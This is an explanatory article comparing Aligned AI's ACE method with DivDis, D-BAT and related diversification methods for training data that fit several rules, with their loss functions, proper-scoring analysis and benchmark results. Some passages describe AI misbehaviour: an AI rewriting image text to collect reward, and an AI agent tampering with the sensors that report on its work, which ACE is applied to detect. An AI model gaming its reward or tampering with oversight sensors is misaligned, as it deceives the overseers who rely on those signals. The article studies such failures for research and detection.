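# Aligned AI's ACE method compared with DivDis and other diverse-hypothesis approaches

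## The shared problem: training data that fit more than one rule

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) and DivDis (Diversify and Disambiguate) are machine-learning methods for use when several rules fit the labelled examples equally well. Both are diversification methods, which train several predictors instead of one, push them to differ on new data, and then use a person's judgment or a few extra labels to choose among them. Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, promotes ACE. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn of Stanford University published DivDis in February 2022.

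### One set of photos, two rules

Suppose someone trains an image classifier on photos of faces. Every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across the photo and the label "happy"; every unsmiling face has the word SAD and the label "sad". A classifier that uses only the expression gets every label right, and so does one that uses only the text. The two give opposite answers on a photo of a smiling face marked SAD. The trainer may have wanted either classifier, and the training photos would be the same in both cases.

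This is underspecification, in which the training data fit several rules equally well and so cannot show which one is intended. The labelled photos are the source data. The target data are unlabelled photos from the new setting, where expression and text sometimes conflict. If the trainer wanted to detect emotions, the text is a spurious correlation, an unintended feature that predicts the label in training. It is a complete spurious correlation because it holds for every training photo. It would be incomplete if the training photos included a few smiling faces marked SAD and labelled by expression. Much of what follows depends on whether the training data include such exceptions.

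The problem also occurs outside toy datasets. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) cites a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) already have a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can score well by detecting the drain, and then do worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, use the word "concept" for a rule that sorts inputs as a person would, such as "expression" or "text". Their mix rate is the share of target data on which the competing concepts disagree. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ it is

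$$r = \Pr_{x \sim \text{target}}\left[C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\right].$$

If 1,000 target photos include 60 smiling faces marked SAD and 40 unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, the mix rate is 10%. At a mix rate of zero the target data repeat the correlation, and nothing in them reveals that there are two rules to separate. (DivDis has a "mix ratio", which is a different quantity. It describes the source data, and runs from 0 for a complete correlation to 1 for source data distributed like the target data.)

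The rules that fit a training set are harder to count than the example suggests, as Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of Aligned AI, explained in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose each training image shows one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features that separate the classes, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of one zero would also separate them, as would hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled target images pair a zero with a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit, but if they show mismatched halves of digits, the useful candidates are the left half and the right half. The unlabelled data therefore determine which of the many possible distinctions matter.

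Lee and colleagues express the same idea formally. Let $\mathcal{L}(f)$ be the average error of a predictor $f$ on the source distribution. The near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{f : \mathcal{L}(f) \le \varepsilon\},$$

that is, every predictor whose source error is at most some small $\varepsilon$. Under a complete correlation both the expression rule and the text rule belong to this set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. Holding back some source photos for validation does not help, since both rules get those right too. The set is also far too large to search. Lee and colleagues therefore treat two predictors as the same if they agree on every target example, which reduces the task to comparing finite lists of predictions.

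### Why the usual methods settle on one rule

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), fits a single predictor to the labelled data. When several rules are consistent with the data, neural networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that fits the labels, which is called simplicity bias.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with images that joined a handwritten digit to a small colour photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Randomising the photograph left their outputs essentially unchanged, while randomising the digit reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the same networks reached 95.4% when it had to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

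In a synthetic variant, the simple feature was noisy and could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature could predict 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy. Shah and colleagues built these datasets to have cleanly separable features, and they only conjecture that the bias is this extreme elsewhere.

Would more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a way to work it out. They model a network as a compressor that minimises

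$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe rule $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule costs by predicting imperfectly. A learner then moves from a simple shortcut $s$ to a complex rule $c$ once

$$N > \frac{L(c) - L(s)}{D(s) - D(c)}.$$

In their experiments on coloured digits, networks switched features as this trade-off predicts. When the correlation is complete, both rules predict the source labels equally well, so $D(s) = D(c)$, the denominator is zero and the network never switches. On this account, increasing the number of matched HAPPY and SAD photos from a thousand to a million would not help.

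Simplicity bias is not always harmful. If the trainer wanted a model that reads the text, and text is easier to learn, standard training gives the right result, but only by luck.

Training several networks from different random starting points may not produce one that learns the other rule. Shah and colleagues found that such ordinary ensembles still ignored every complex feature in their datasets. Lee and colleagues tested a pair of independently trained networks on bird photographs in which every training waterbird had a water background and every landbird a land background. Worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where a predictor does worst, here birds on the "wrong" background) was 34.8%. Using target labels to pick the better network raised it only to 36.0%, so there was hardly any useful difference between the two.

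More recent evidence is somewhat mixed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, in which a trained classifier adapts to corrupted images without labels by making its own predictions more confident. Five runs that differed only in random seed ended with nearly identical confidence scores, yet their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so chance alone can evidently produce different solutions. However, independently adapted models also tended to drift along similar paths, and explicitly pushing them apart gave better results. Random variation therefore gives some diversity, but there is no reason to expect it to produce one model that relies on expression and another that relies on text.

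Another family of methods does address spurious correlations by giving more weight to the exceptions. Group DRO trains for the subgroup with the highest loss. JTT ("just train twice") finds the examples that a first model gets wrong and emphasises them in a second round. Both methods need some exceptions in the source data, such as a few smiling faces marked SAD, because otherwise there are no examples to give more weight. When Lee and colleagues ran both methods on the digit-and-photograph task with no exceptions in the source data, neither beat random guessing. As they added exceptions, the gap between these methods and DivDis closed.

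### Learning several rules, then choosing

Diversification methods first learn several predictors that all fit the source labels but give different answers on target data. These predictors are often heads, meaning separate output layers on one shared network. The methods then select one predictor using either a person's choice or a small number of target labels. ACE, DivDis and similar methods differ in how they reward disagreement between predictors.

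Lee and colleagues illustrate the scheme with cows photographed on grass and camels photographed on sand. If one head has learned to sort by animal and another by background, the true label of a single cow in a desert is enough to choose between them. They describe three ways to make the choice:

- **Active querying** ranks the target examples by how much the heads disagree and asks for labels on the top few. In their experiments one label was sometimes enough, though their default was 16.
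- **Random querying** labels an arbitrary sample of target data. Someone can do this in advance, but many of the labels are wasted. At a mix rate of 10%, a randomly chosen photo separates the two rules only one time in ten, so a person would label ten photos on average before finding a useful one.
- **Inspection** uses a visualisation tool to highlight the part of the image behind each head's prediction. A person who knows that the face matters and the text does not can choose a head from source photos alone.

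No method of this kind can recover the intended rule from the source labels. If a procedure returned the expression rule when given the labelled HAPPY and SAD photos, it would also return that rule when the trainer wanted the text rule, because the photos and labels would be identical. Adding unlabelled target photos doesn't help, since they would be identical too. A preference for simple or complex rules is a guess about what the trainer intended. When a person inspects the highlighted regions to choose a rule, that person supplies the missing information.

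The second stage also depends on the first having worked. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature while still fitting every source label. The intended rule may then be missing from the candidates, in which case a label can only help select the least bad one.

### Aligned AI and concept extrapolation

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong founded Aligned AI to work on a much broader version of this problem. Armstrong had been a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Gorman had also done research at Oxford, according to Fortune (2023). The company launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation, and its purpose is to reduce existential risk from AI, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page. The next month, in *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong described it as a startup for applied alignment research. Alignment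 is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

Armstrong starts from "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting because conditions, or the AI's understanding of them, have changed. The remedy is concept extrapolation, which means correctly extending a concept learned in a narrow setting to new settings. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gave examples from physics. Energy after relativity is not quite the same concept as energy before it, but clearly continues it. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's definition and the feeling of being hot or cold. Armstrong places all such cases on one continuum, from easy ones, such as a car painted a new colour, to hard ones, such as a complete change of world-model.

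This ambiguity matters for alignment because it can also affect an AI's goals. As an AI becomes more capable, its model of the world improves, and a goal defined in terms of the old model may have several possible meanings in the new one. Armstrong used the HAPPY and SAD photos as a small example. Suppose an AI earns reward for images labelled "happy" and later gains the ability to edit the text on them. It can then write HAPPY across unsmiling faces, so its reward no longer matches what people wanted. A related failure is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. In both cases, Armstrong proposes that the AI should notice the ambiguity, generate the candidate goals, and find out which one people meant.

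Armstrong calls concept extrapolation "the very center" of alignment. Armstrong's founding post, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, goes further and describes value extrapolation, the special case in which the concept is a value or goal, as necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. These are large claims for an image-classification method, and Armstrong was more cautious in the interview, saying that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. Image classification was the easiest place to start and had some commercial uses.

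For an AI trained on videos of happy people, the rule that fits best is "produce such videos". Armstrong believes, but has not proved, that "make actual people happy" ranks close behind for any system with a good model of the world. Diversification depends on something like this being true, because a person cannot choose a rule that the first stage never finds.

In 2022 Armstrong described concept extrapolation as having two stages, generating possible extrapolations and choosing among them, and took the names "diversify" and "disambiguate" from the DivDis paper. Aligned AI would mostly work on diversifying, which has to come first. For a concept such as liberty, there may be no single right extrapolation to choose. In such cases, Armstrong falls back on a cautious blend, for example adding the logarithms of the candidate goals so that neither can fall close to zero. Armstrong calls this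 a placeholder and concedes that it does not really work when two candidates are direct opposites.

Aligned AI's own algorithm has appeared in three forms. In 2022 the company reported HappyFaces results for a method called "extrapolate" and a variant tuned for low mix rates, and said that publication would follow. In 2023 it announced a result on the video game CoinRun for an algorithm called ACE, but did not disclose how it worked. In September 2025 Daniels and colleagues published a training rule for ACE that outsiders can check, and noted that a patent was pending. They present ACE as a class of algorithms and test it on image and text classifiers, not on game-playing agents. The three forms may share a core idea, but no publication shows that they are the same algorithm, and a result for one is not evidence about the others.

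## How the training rules differ

Each diversification method pushes its predictors apart by adding a term to the usual loss. The methods differ in what this term measures and which images it covers. Only the version of ACE published in September 2025 can be compared in this way.

### Different gradients at the training points

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare how predictors respond to small changes in their input. A classifier's input gradient shows how much its top score would change if each feature of the image changed slightly. In the HAPPY and SAD photos, a classifier that relies on the text has large gradients around the letters, and one that relies on the expression has them around the mouth. For two classifiers $g_1$ and $g_2$ and an image with features $h$, the overlap is

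$$\delta_{12}(h) = \nabla g_1^{*}(h) \cdot \nabla g_2^{*}(h),$$

where $g^{*}$ is the top score. Training minimises

$$\sum_i R(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \delta_{ij}(h^k),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $k$ runs over the training examples.

Later papers differ on whether this method uses target data. Lee and colleagues list it among methods that do, while Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, and Daniels and colleagues describe it as not using any. The original paper supports the second reading, because the penalty covers only labelled training images and further information is used only afterwards, when someone selects a model.

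A penalty at the training points can still affect predictions elsewhere. The classifiers all give the same answers at those points, but their slopes differ, so their predictions separate as the input moves away. But nothing steers this separation towards useful features. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agree to Disagree* that two networks can have perpendicular gradients in many ways while still encoding the same information. That may be why the method needs so many models. Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 models on images with only four predictive parts, and the average accuracy over those parts was still rising slightly at 96.

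### Disagreement on target data

DivDis compares predictions instead of gradients, and does so on target images. It minimises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i, \hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent, so it is zero only when they are independent.

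Why not simply reward disagreement? Lee and colleagues answer that a head and its exact reversal disagree on everything while relying on the same features. Independence has a loophole of its own, though, because a head that answers "happy" to every target photo is independent of any other head. An optional second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_i) = D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y))$, closes it by keeping each head's label proportions close to a chosen distribution $p(y)$, usually that of the source labels. With two heads, training minimises

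$$R(f_1) + R(f_2) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_1, f_2) + \lambda_2 \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_1) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(f_2)\big],$$

where $R$ is again the ordinary loss on source labels, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are adjustable weights.

Pagliardini and colleagues do reward plain disagreement. Their method, D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), trains one model in the standard way, freezes it, and then trains a second to fit the source labels while contradicting the first on every target image. The added cost for a target image $x$ is

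$$\mathcal{A}_x = -\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models would answer differently if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much this cost counts against the source loss.

D-BAT rests on a worst-case argument. The target labels are unknown, so the second model should fit the source data while differing as much as possible from the first. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case. If colour and shape both predict the label, the first model has learned colour, and the target data contain only mismatched combinations (a mix rate of 1), then the second model learns shape.

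They also argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, because two models that always contradict each other have maximal mutual information and so count as not diverse at all. In their test on points in a plane, minimising mutual information selected a diagonal boundary that mixed the two features, while maximising disagreement selected the correct boundary. But they drew the unlabelled points only from regions where the two rules conflict, so the mix rate was again 1.

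Benoit and colleagues later proved that the outcome depends on how often the two rules disagree on target data. In a similar task with straight-line boundaries, where the first classifier has learned the spurious rule, D-BAT's second classifier recovers the true rule if the rules always disagree, while a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in turn recovers it if they disagree on half of the target data. Neither measure of diversity is right in general, because each assumes a particular rate of disagreement.

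### The published ACE, step by step

ACE turns that assumption into a setting. The user supplies a lower bound $\bar r$ on the mix rate, and training proceeds as follows.

1. Fit every head to the source labels, with the usual loss.
2. Divide the bound among the possible patterns of disagreement. Two heads have two patterns, (0,1) and (1,0), and by default each gets half of $\bar r$. With $N_T$ target images, pattern $g$ gets a quota of $k_g = \lfloor N_T \bar r_g \rfloor$ images.
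3. For each pattern, pick the $k_g$ target images most likely to show it, by multiplying the heads' probabilities. Suppose head 1 gives "happy" a probability of 70% on some photo and head 2 gives it 40%. The photo scores $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$ for the pattern (happy, unhappy) and $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ for the reverse.
4. Treat the pattern as the correct labels for the chosen images. If the photo above makes the quota for (happy, unhappy), head 1 becomes surer that it is happy and head 2 surer that it is not. Images outside the quotas add nothing to the target loss.
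5. Start with a bound of zero and raise it in equal steps, once per pass through the data, until it reaches $\bar r$.

With two heads, and leaving out adjustable weights, the target loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_T = \frac{1}{k_{01}} \sum_{i \in \text{Top}_{01}} \big[\ell(0 \mid x_i, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x_i, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k_{10}} \sum_{j \in \text{Top}_{10}} \big[\ell(1 \mid x_j, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x_j, \theta_2)\big],$$

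where $\text{Top}_{01}$ is the set of images chosen for pattern (0,1), and $\ell(y \mid x, \theta)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head with parameters $\theta$ gives to label $y$.

Equal quotas fail when one pattern of disagreement is much more common than the other. In one face dataset that Daniels and colleagues use, the two concepts are hair colour and gender, and one pattern accounts for 49% of the target images and the other for 1%. A bound of 0.1 would require each pattern to appear in 5% of images, which is more than the rarer one does. For such data they rank all pairs of image and pattern together and take the top $\lceil N_T \bar r \rceil$, so that one pattern can fill most of the quota.

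### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 target photos, half showing smiling faces and half carrying the word HAPPY. Expression and text agree on 90 photos, while five smiling faces are marked SAD and five unsmiling ones are marked HAPPY. Suppose also that a model has the correct pair of heads, one for expression and one for text, and that each head assigns probability 1 to its answers. We can compare the training rules by the loss each assigns to this pair.

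For DivDis, the four combinations of answers have frequencies 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, where independence would give 0.25 each. The mutual information is

$$2 \times 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.25} = 0.529 - 0.161 \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The label-proportion term adds nothing if the user expects half the photos to be labelled happy.

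D-BAT's loss is $-\ln 1 = 0$ on each of the ten photos in dispute. On each of the other 90, the probability that the heads differ is 0, so the loss is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite. Real heads are never completely certain, so their loss is finite. Averaged over all 100 photos, it is about 3.5 nats at 99% certainty and about 7.7 at 99.99%, and it keeps growing as certainty increases.

With a bound of 0.1, ACE picks five photos for each pattern. These are the ten photos on which the concepts disagree, so the loss is zero. With a bound of 0.5, it has to pick 25 for each pattern, but only five of them actually fit the pattern. On each of the other 20, one head's output has to differ from its own concept, which again gives a loss of $-\ln 0$. If the heads are 99% certain instead, the total loss is about 7.4 nats.

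The same arithmetic gives the loss for some wrong pairs of heads. The table assumes that every head is certain, fits the source labels and classifies half the target photos as happy, and that disagreements split evenly between the two patterns.

| Pair of heads | Standard training | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one concept | 0 | 0.69 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
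| The correct pair (10 disagreements) | 0 | 0.37 | unbounded | 0 | unbounded |
| A pair with 50 disagreements | 0 | 0 | unbounded | 0 | 0 |
| A pair with 100 disagreements | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Proper scoring

Daniels and colleagues call a loss "proper" if the correct answer has the lowest possible value. In the table, the DivDis and D-BAT losses are both lower for some wrong pair than for the correct one, so neither is proper at a mix rate of 10%. ACE is proper with a bound of 0.1 but not with a bound of 0.5.

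Their general result, proved for two concepts, has the same form. DivDis is proper only when the concepts are independent on the target data, which means a mix rate of

$$r^{*} = \Pr(C_1 = 0)\Pr(C_2 = 1) + \Pr(C_1 = 1)\Pr(C_2 = 0).$$

This is 0.5 when each concept is true of half the images, but only 0.18 when each is true of a tenth. D-BAT is proper only at a mix rate of 1. ACE is proper whenever the bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true rate. This is an advantage because a user can meet this condition without knowing the exact mix rate.

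However, although a proper loss does not penalise the right answer, wrong answers may score equally well. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that standard training is trivially proper, since any heads that fit the source labels minimise its loss. ACE with a very low bound is hardly different. In the example, if head 1 follows the expression rule, head 2 could label the photos in $2^{100}$ ways. A bound of 0.1 requires at least five disagreements in each direction, and all but about one in two billion of those labellings meet this requirement. The loss scores nearly all of these the same as the text rule. Raising the bound excludes more wrong answers but risks excluding the right one.

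Benoit and colleagues prove that, for 100 target images, there can be a set of 199 rules in which any two disagree on at least half the images and none is more accurate than chance. Disagreement alone therefore cannot lead a diversity method to the text rule. A method that finds it must rely mostly on the network's own bias toward some features over others, and the loss only moves the network off the first solution it finds.

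The proof for ACE also doesn't account for training on small batches. ACE fills its quotas from each batch, and Daniels and colleagues list target batches of 64 for its image datasets. If each pattern has a true rate of 5% and the bound matches it, the quota is three images per pattern, but about 37% of random batches will contain fewer than three images of a given pattern. In those batches, ACE pushes heads to disagree where the concepts agree. Setting the bound well below the true rate makes this rarer. Pagliardini and colleagues observe a similar problem in DivDis, because mutual information is a property of the whole dataset and a small batch gives only a rough estimate. D-BAT avoids this problem because its loss is a plain sum over images.

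An improper loss can still work in practice. Pagliardini and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 1 down to one millionth, and recommend small ones when the target data resemble the source data. If the weight is small enough, the second model can match the first on images where the rules agree, despite D-BAT's penalty. The best weight then probably depends on the mix rate, as Daniels and colleagues suggest, so $\alpha$ serves part of the same purpose as ACE's bound. It is harder to set, though, because a weight of one millionth, unlike a mix rate, has no clear meaning to a user.

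### Sparse regions and joint training

Daniels and colleagues also claim that ACE has the advantage of placing decision boundaries in sparse regions, where there are few images. Training heads to be confident about the chosen images pushes the boundaries away from those images and towards the gaps between clusters. If human concepts also divide the data at these gaps, ACE should tend to find those concepts instead of blends of them.

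Unlike DivDis, ACE penalizes a head for being undecided. DivDis computes mutual information from averaged probabilities, so a head that gives both labels 50% on every target photo counts as perfectly independent and has balanced label proportions. ACE would add a penalty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for each photo in its quotas. D-BAT adds the same penalty per photo when its first model is certain and its second is undecided, so ACE has this advantage only over DivDis. ACE's penalty applies only to the photos it selects, so a decision boundary could still run through a dense group of photos outside the quotas.

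Daniels and colleagues appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis to support the claim that human concepts fall at gaps in the data. The hypothesis is that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world has those divisions in it. The ACE toy dataset cannot test the claim because its construction creates the gaps. Lee and colleagues had spread points evenly over the four quarters of a square, but the ACE version gathers them into four tight clusters.

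The other claim is that ACE can train all its heads together, while D-BAT has to train its models in turn. DivDis also trains its heads together, so this is an advantage only over D-BAT. When neither concept is much simpler than the other, D-BAT's first model may learn a boundary that mixes the two, and a second model trained to contradict that mixture won't necessarily learn either concept. In an experiment consistent with this explanation, Daniels and colleagues used bird photographs with some exceptions to the correlation and gave D-BAT's first model separate labels for the background. Its average accuracy on bird type rose from 60.2% to 89.6%.

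The evidence that D-BAT cannot train jointly is weaker. Pagliardini and colleagues call joint training unstable in their main text, but in an appendix they report "some successes" and object instead that it can lose the simplest solution, which may be the intended one. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained five models at once with D-BAT's loss on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They kept most of the network frozen and trained only its last two layers. The ensemble kept an accuracy of about 85% but showed little diversity, with the five models giving an average of only 1.04 to 1.91 different answers per image, depending on the dataset. Joint training with this loss is evidently possible, at least in this restricted form.

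### What ACE takes from self-training

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that much of ACE's method comes from self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. In pseudo-labelling, a standard form of self-training, the model's best guess becomes a hard label that is treated as true in further training. ACE takes its confident targets and its preference for sparse regions from this technique. Its gradual schedule also follows earlier work on pseudo-labelling, and its selection of only the most likely images resembles the confidence thresholds that others had used to keep a model from reinforcing its own mistakes.

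Ordinary self-training finds images on which a model is already fairly sure of its answer and strengthens that answer. ACE's own contribution is to use images on which two heads already favor different answers and strengthen both, with a quota set by the assumed mix rate. This carries the usual risk of self-training, because training will amplify the heads' small initial differences even if they reflect lighting or image quality.

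Concentrating disagreement on selected examples also has a precedent. Rubinstein and colleagues weight each labelled training example by how badly the ensemble predicts it and push models to disagree most on the hardest ones. ACE selects unlabelled target images by predicted disagreement rather than error.

### Choosing the final rule

The methods differ less in how they choose among the rules they have learned. Teney and colleagues leave the choice to a separate step that can use any extra information, such as a small labelled sample from the new setting or an expert's inspection. Their experiments report the model that did best on the test data, which shows what a perfect choice would achieve. Pagliardini and colleagues select the model with the highest validation accuracy. In their synthetic tasks, the validation images had a random spurious feature, so the labels on those images provided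 the information needed to choose. They also offer an average of the models' predictions, but where two confident models contradict each other, the average is close to 50%, which indicates uncertainty but doesn't show which model is right.

DivDis has the most developed procedure for choosing a head. It scores each image by $\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|$, the total distance between the heads' predictions, to choose which ones to label, then keeps the head that gets the most of those labels right. Lee and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labels needed that depends only on the number of heads and the gap in accuracy between the best head and the next best. They add that a person need not inspect the heads if the dataset already has outlines of the relevant objects, since a program could compare those outlines with the region each head relies on.

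The ACE paper proposes using a few target labels to select a head, or keeping the whole ensemble to signal uncertainty, but develops no selection procedure. In its main experiments, Daniels and colleagues matched heads to concepts using labelled test data. One application, detecting whether an AI agent has tampered with the sensors that report on its work, needs no labels to select a head. In the test data the agent tampers only when the outcome is bad, so sensors may report success after a failure but never failure after a success. Daniels and colleagues train on that one pattern of disagreement, which fixes each head's role in advance. They want the head that learns to answer "bad" on the disputed cases.

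## What the classification experiments show

### DivDis in 2022

Lee and colleagues created Waterbirds-CC by removing the images that broke the correlation between bird type and background from the standard Waterbirds dataset. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on it, against 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks and 33.4% for the gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues. This was a weak test of the gradient penalty, because Lee and colleagues implemented it with only two models, whereas Teney and colleagues had trained dozens. The comparison with the ordinary pair is stronger evidence for DivDis, which also used only two predictors.

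DivDis used 4 target labels to choose a head and beat two methods that used 128. One added the labelled target photos to the training set and trained in the standard way. The other, deep feature reweighting, retrained only the last layer of a trained network on a balanced set of labelled photos. Unlike DivDis, neither used the unlabelled target photos, so some of DivDis's advantage may come from having more data.

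Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting tumours, in which nobody had constructed the competing rules. The target images come from a hospital absent from the training data. DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled target data.

### HappyFaces and its successors

In July 2022 Aligned AI turned the HAPPY and SAD photos into a benchmark called HappyFaces. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and text. An algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for expression and one for text, without being told which combination any of these images shows. A validation set with equal numbers of each combination then tests both classifiers.

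Aligned AI proposed two measures:

- the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right
- average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect score is 1.

Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own "extrapolate" method and the variant tuned for low mix rates. The best results it reported were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903. As Aligned AI pointed out, mostly random behaviour can score 0.75, so these results are less impressive than they look. For example, two heads that both classify by the text get 100% on text and 50% on expression, an average of 75%. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score.

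The chosen range of mix rates also favoured Aligned AI's methods. Aligned AI noted that DivDis works best at a mix rate of around 50%, and the second measure only covers rates up to 30%. Low mix rates are worth testing because a new setting may contain few conflicts, but better results at low rates are weak evidence of which method is better at higher rates.

Aligned AI also ran a demonstration based on an old story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and empty forests photographed on dark ones, and it learned to detect brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier, and a person could tell which one detected tanks from the two photos on which the classifiers disagreed most. The demonstration shows how a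 person might choose between classifiers, but it gives no accuracy figure to compare with DivDis.

The first outside scores on images of this kind came from a French contest that, according to its organiser EffiSciences, was inspired by HappyFaces. EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023) describes photos of faces with the word "old" or "young" written across them. The word matches the person's age in all 20,000 labelled images and conflicts with it in half of the roughly 70,000 unlabelled ones. After training on a subset of the data, DivDis scored 64% on age, compared with the 50% that a classifier reading only the text would score. On an easier version with hair colour in place of age, DivDis scored 97%. Both versions had the mix rate that suits DivDis best, so the difficulty of the feature evidently matters a lot too. EffiSciences gave no score for any Aligned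 AI method.

### Six datasets and five mix rates

Daniels and colleagues published the fullest comparison in 2025. Armstrong and Gorman are two of its six authors, and Aligned AI partly funded it. They tested ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and standard training on six datasets with complete correlations. Three were artificial: points on a plane, digits joined to pictures of clothing, and digits joined to pictures of vehicles. The other three were more realistic: Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC (hair colour and gender in photos of celebrities) and a language task in which negation words revealed whether one sentence contradicted another.

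The experiments varied the mix rate of each dataset's target data (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0) and ran every configuration with three random seeds. Each method was scored by its average accuracy on both concepts, compared with standard training. ACE ran with two bounds, 0.1 and 0.5. The results below are averaged over the datasets.

- **ACE 0.1** did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose.
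- **ACE 0.5** did best at 0.5 and above, and badly when the true rate was below its bound.
- **DivDis** had its best results at 0.5 and got worse in both directions.
- **D-BAT** had its best results at 1.0, but its median was low throughout.

This is roughly what the theory of proper scoring predicts. ACE 0.5 also beat DivDis and D-BAT at the mix rates that suit those methods best, so a mismatch in mix rate can't explain these wins. But neither ACE setting won everywhere, so a user who guesses the bound wrongly could do better with another method.

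On the three realistic datasets, ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy on the intended concept was about as high as any other method's, or higher, across the mix rates, including those below its bound. Raising the bound gradually during training probably helped, since doing so substantially improved ACE 0.5 at low mix rates in a separate test.

The comparison is less clean because Daniels and colleagues used different versions of ACE on different datasets. They gave it a separate quota for each pattern of disagreement on the artificial datasets, where the patterns are equally common, and one pooled quota on the realistic datasets, where they are not. When they swapped the two versions, performance fell significantly. A user with unlabelled data would have to guess which version to use.

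Changing the mix rate also changed how common each label was. On CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 0.75, the mix rate at which DivDis's loss is proper was about 0.75, and at a mix rate of 1.0 it was 0.96. DivDis was therefore much better matched to that dataset at high mix rates than one would expect from the usual figure of 0.5.

The tuning may have hurt D-BAT's results. Daniels and colleagues chose the weight on each method's disagreement loss without using target labels, by picking the weight that gave the lowest sum of source and target losses on held-out data. They concede that this criterion suits D-BAT poorly. It gave D-BAT a weight between 0.1 and 0.3 on five of the six datasets, while they cite 0.0001 to 0.01 as the range found effective in the D-BAT paper.

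ACE's total validation loss correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy, whereas for DivDis and D-BAT the correlation depended on the mix rate. This makes ACE easier to tune without target labels.

### Setting the bound

A user who doesn't know the mix rate still has to choose a bound, which Daniels and colleagues call one of ACE's two fundamental limitations. They propose training ACE with a range of bounds and watching the validation loss. In theory, the loss should stay about level until the bound passes the true mix rate, then rise because ACE starts forcing heads to disagree where the concepts agree. The user picks the highest bound before the loss rises.

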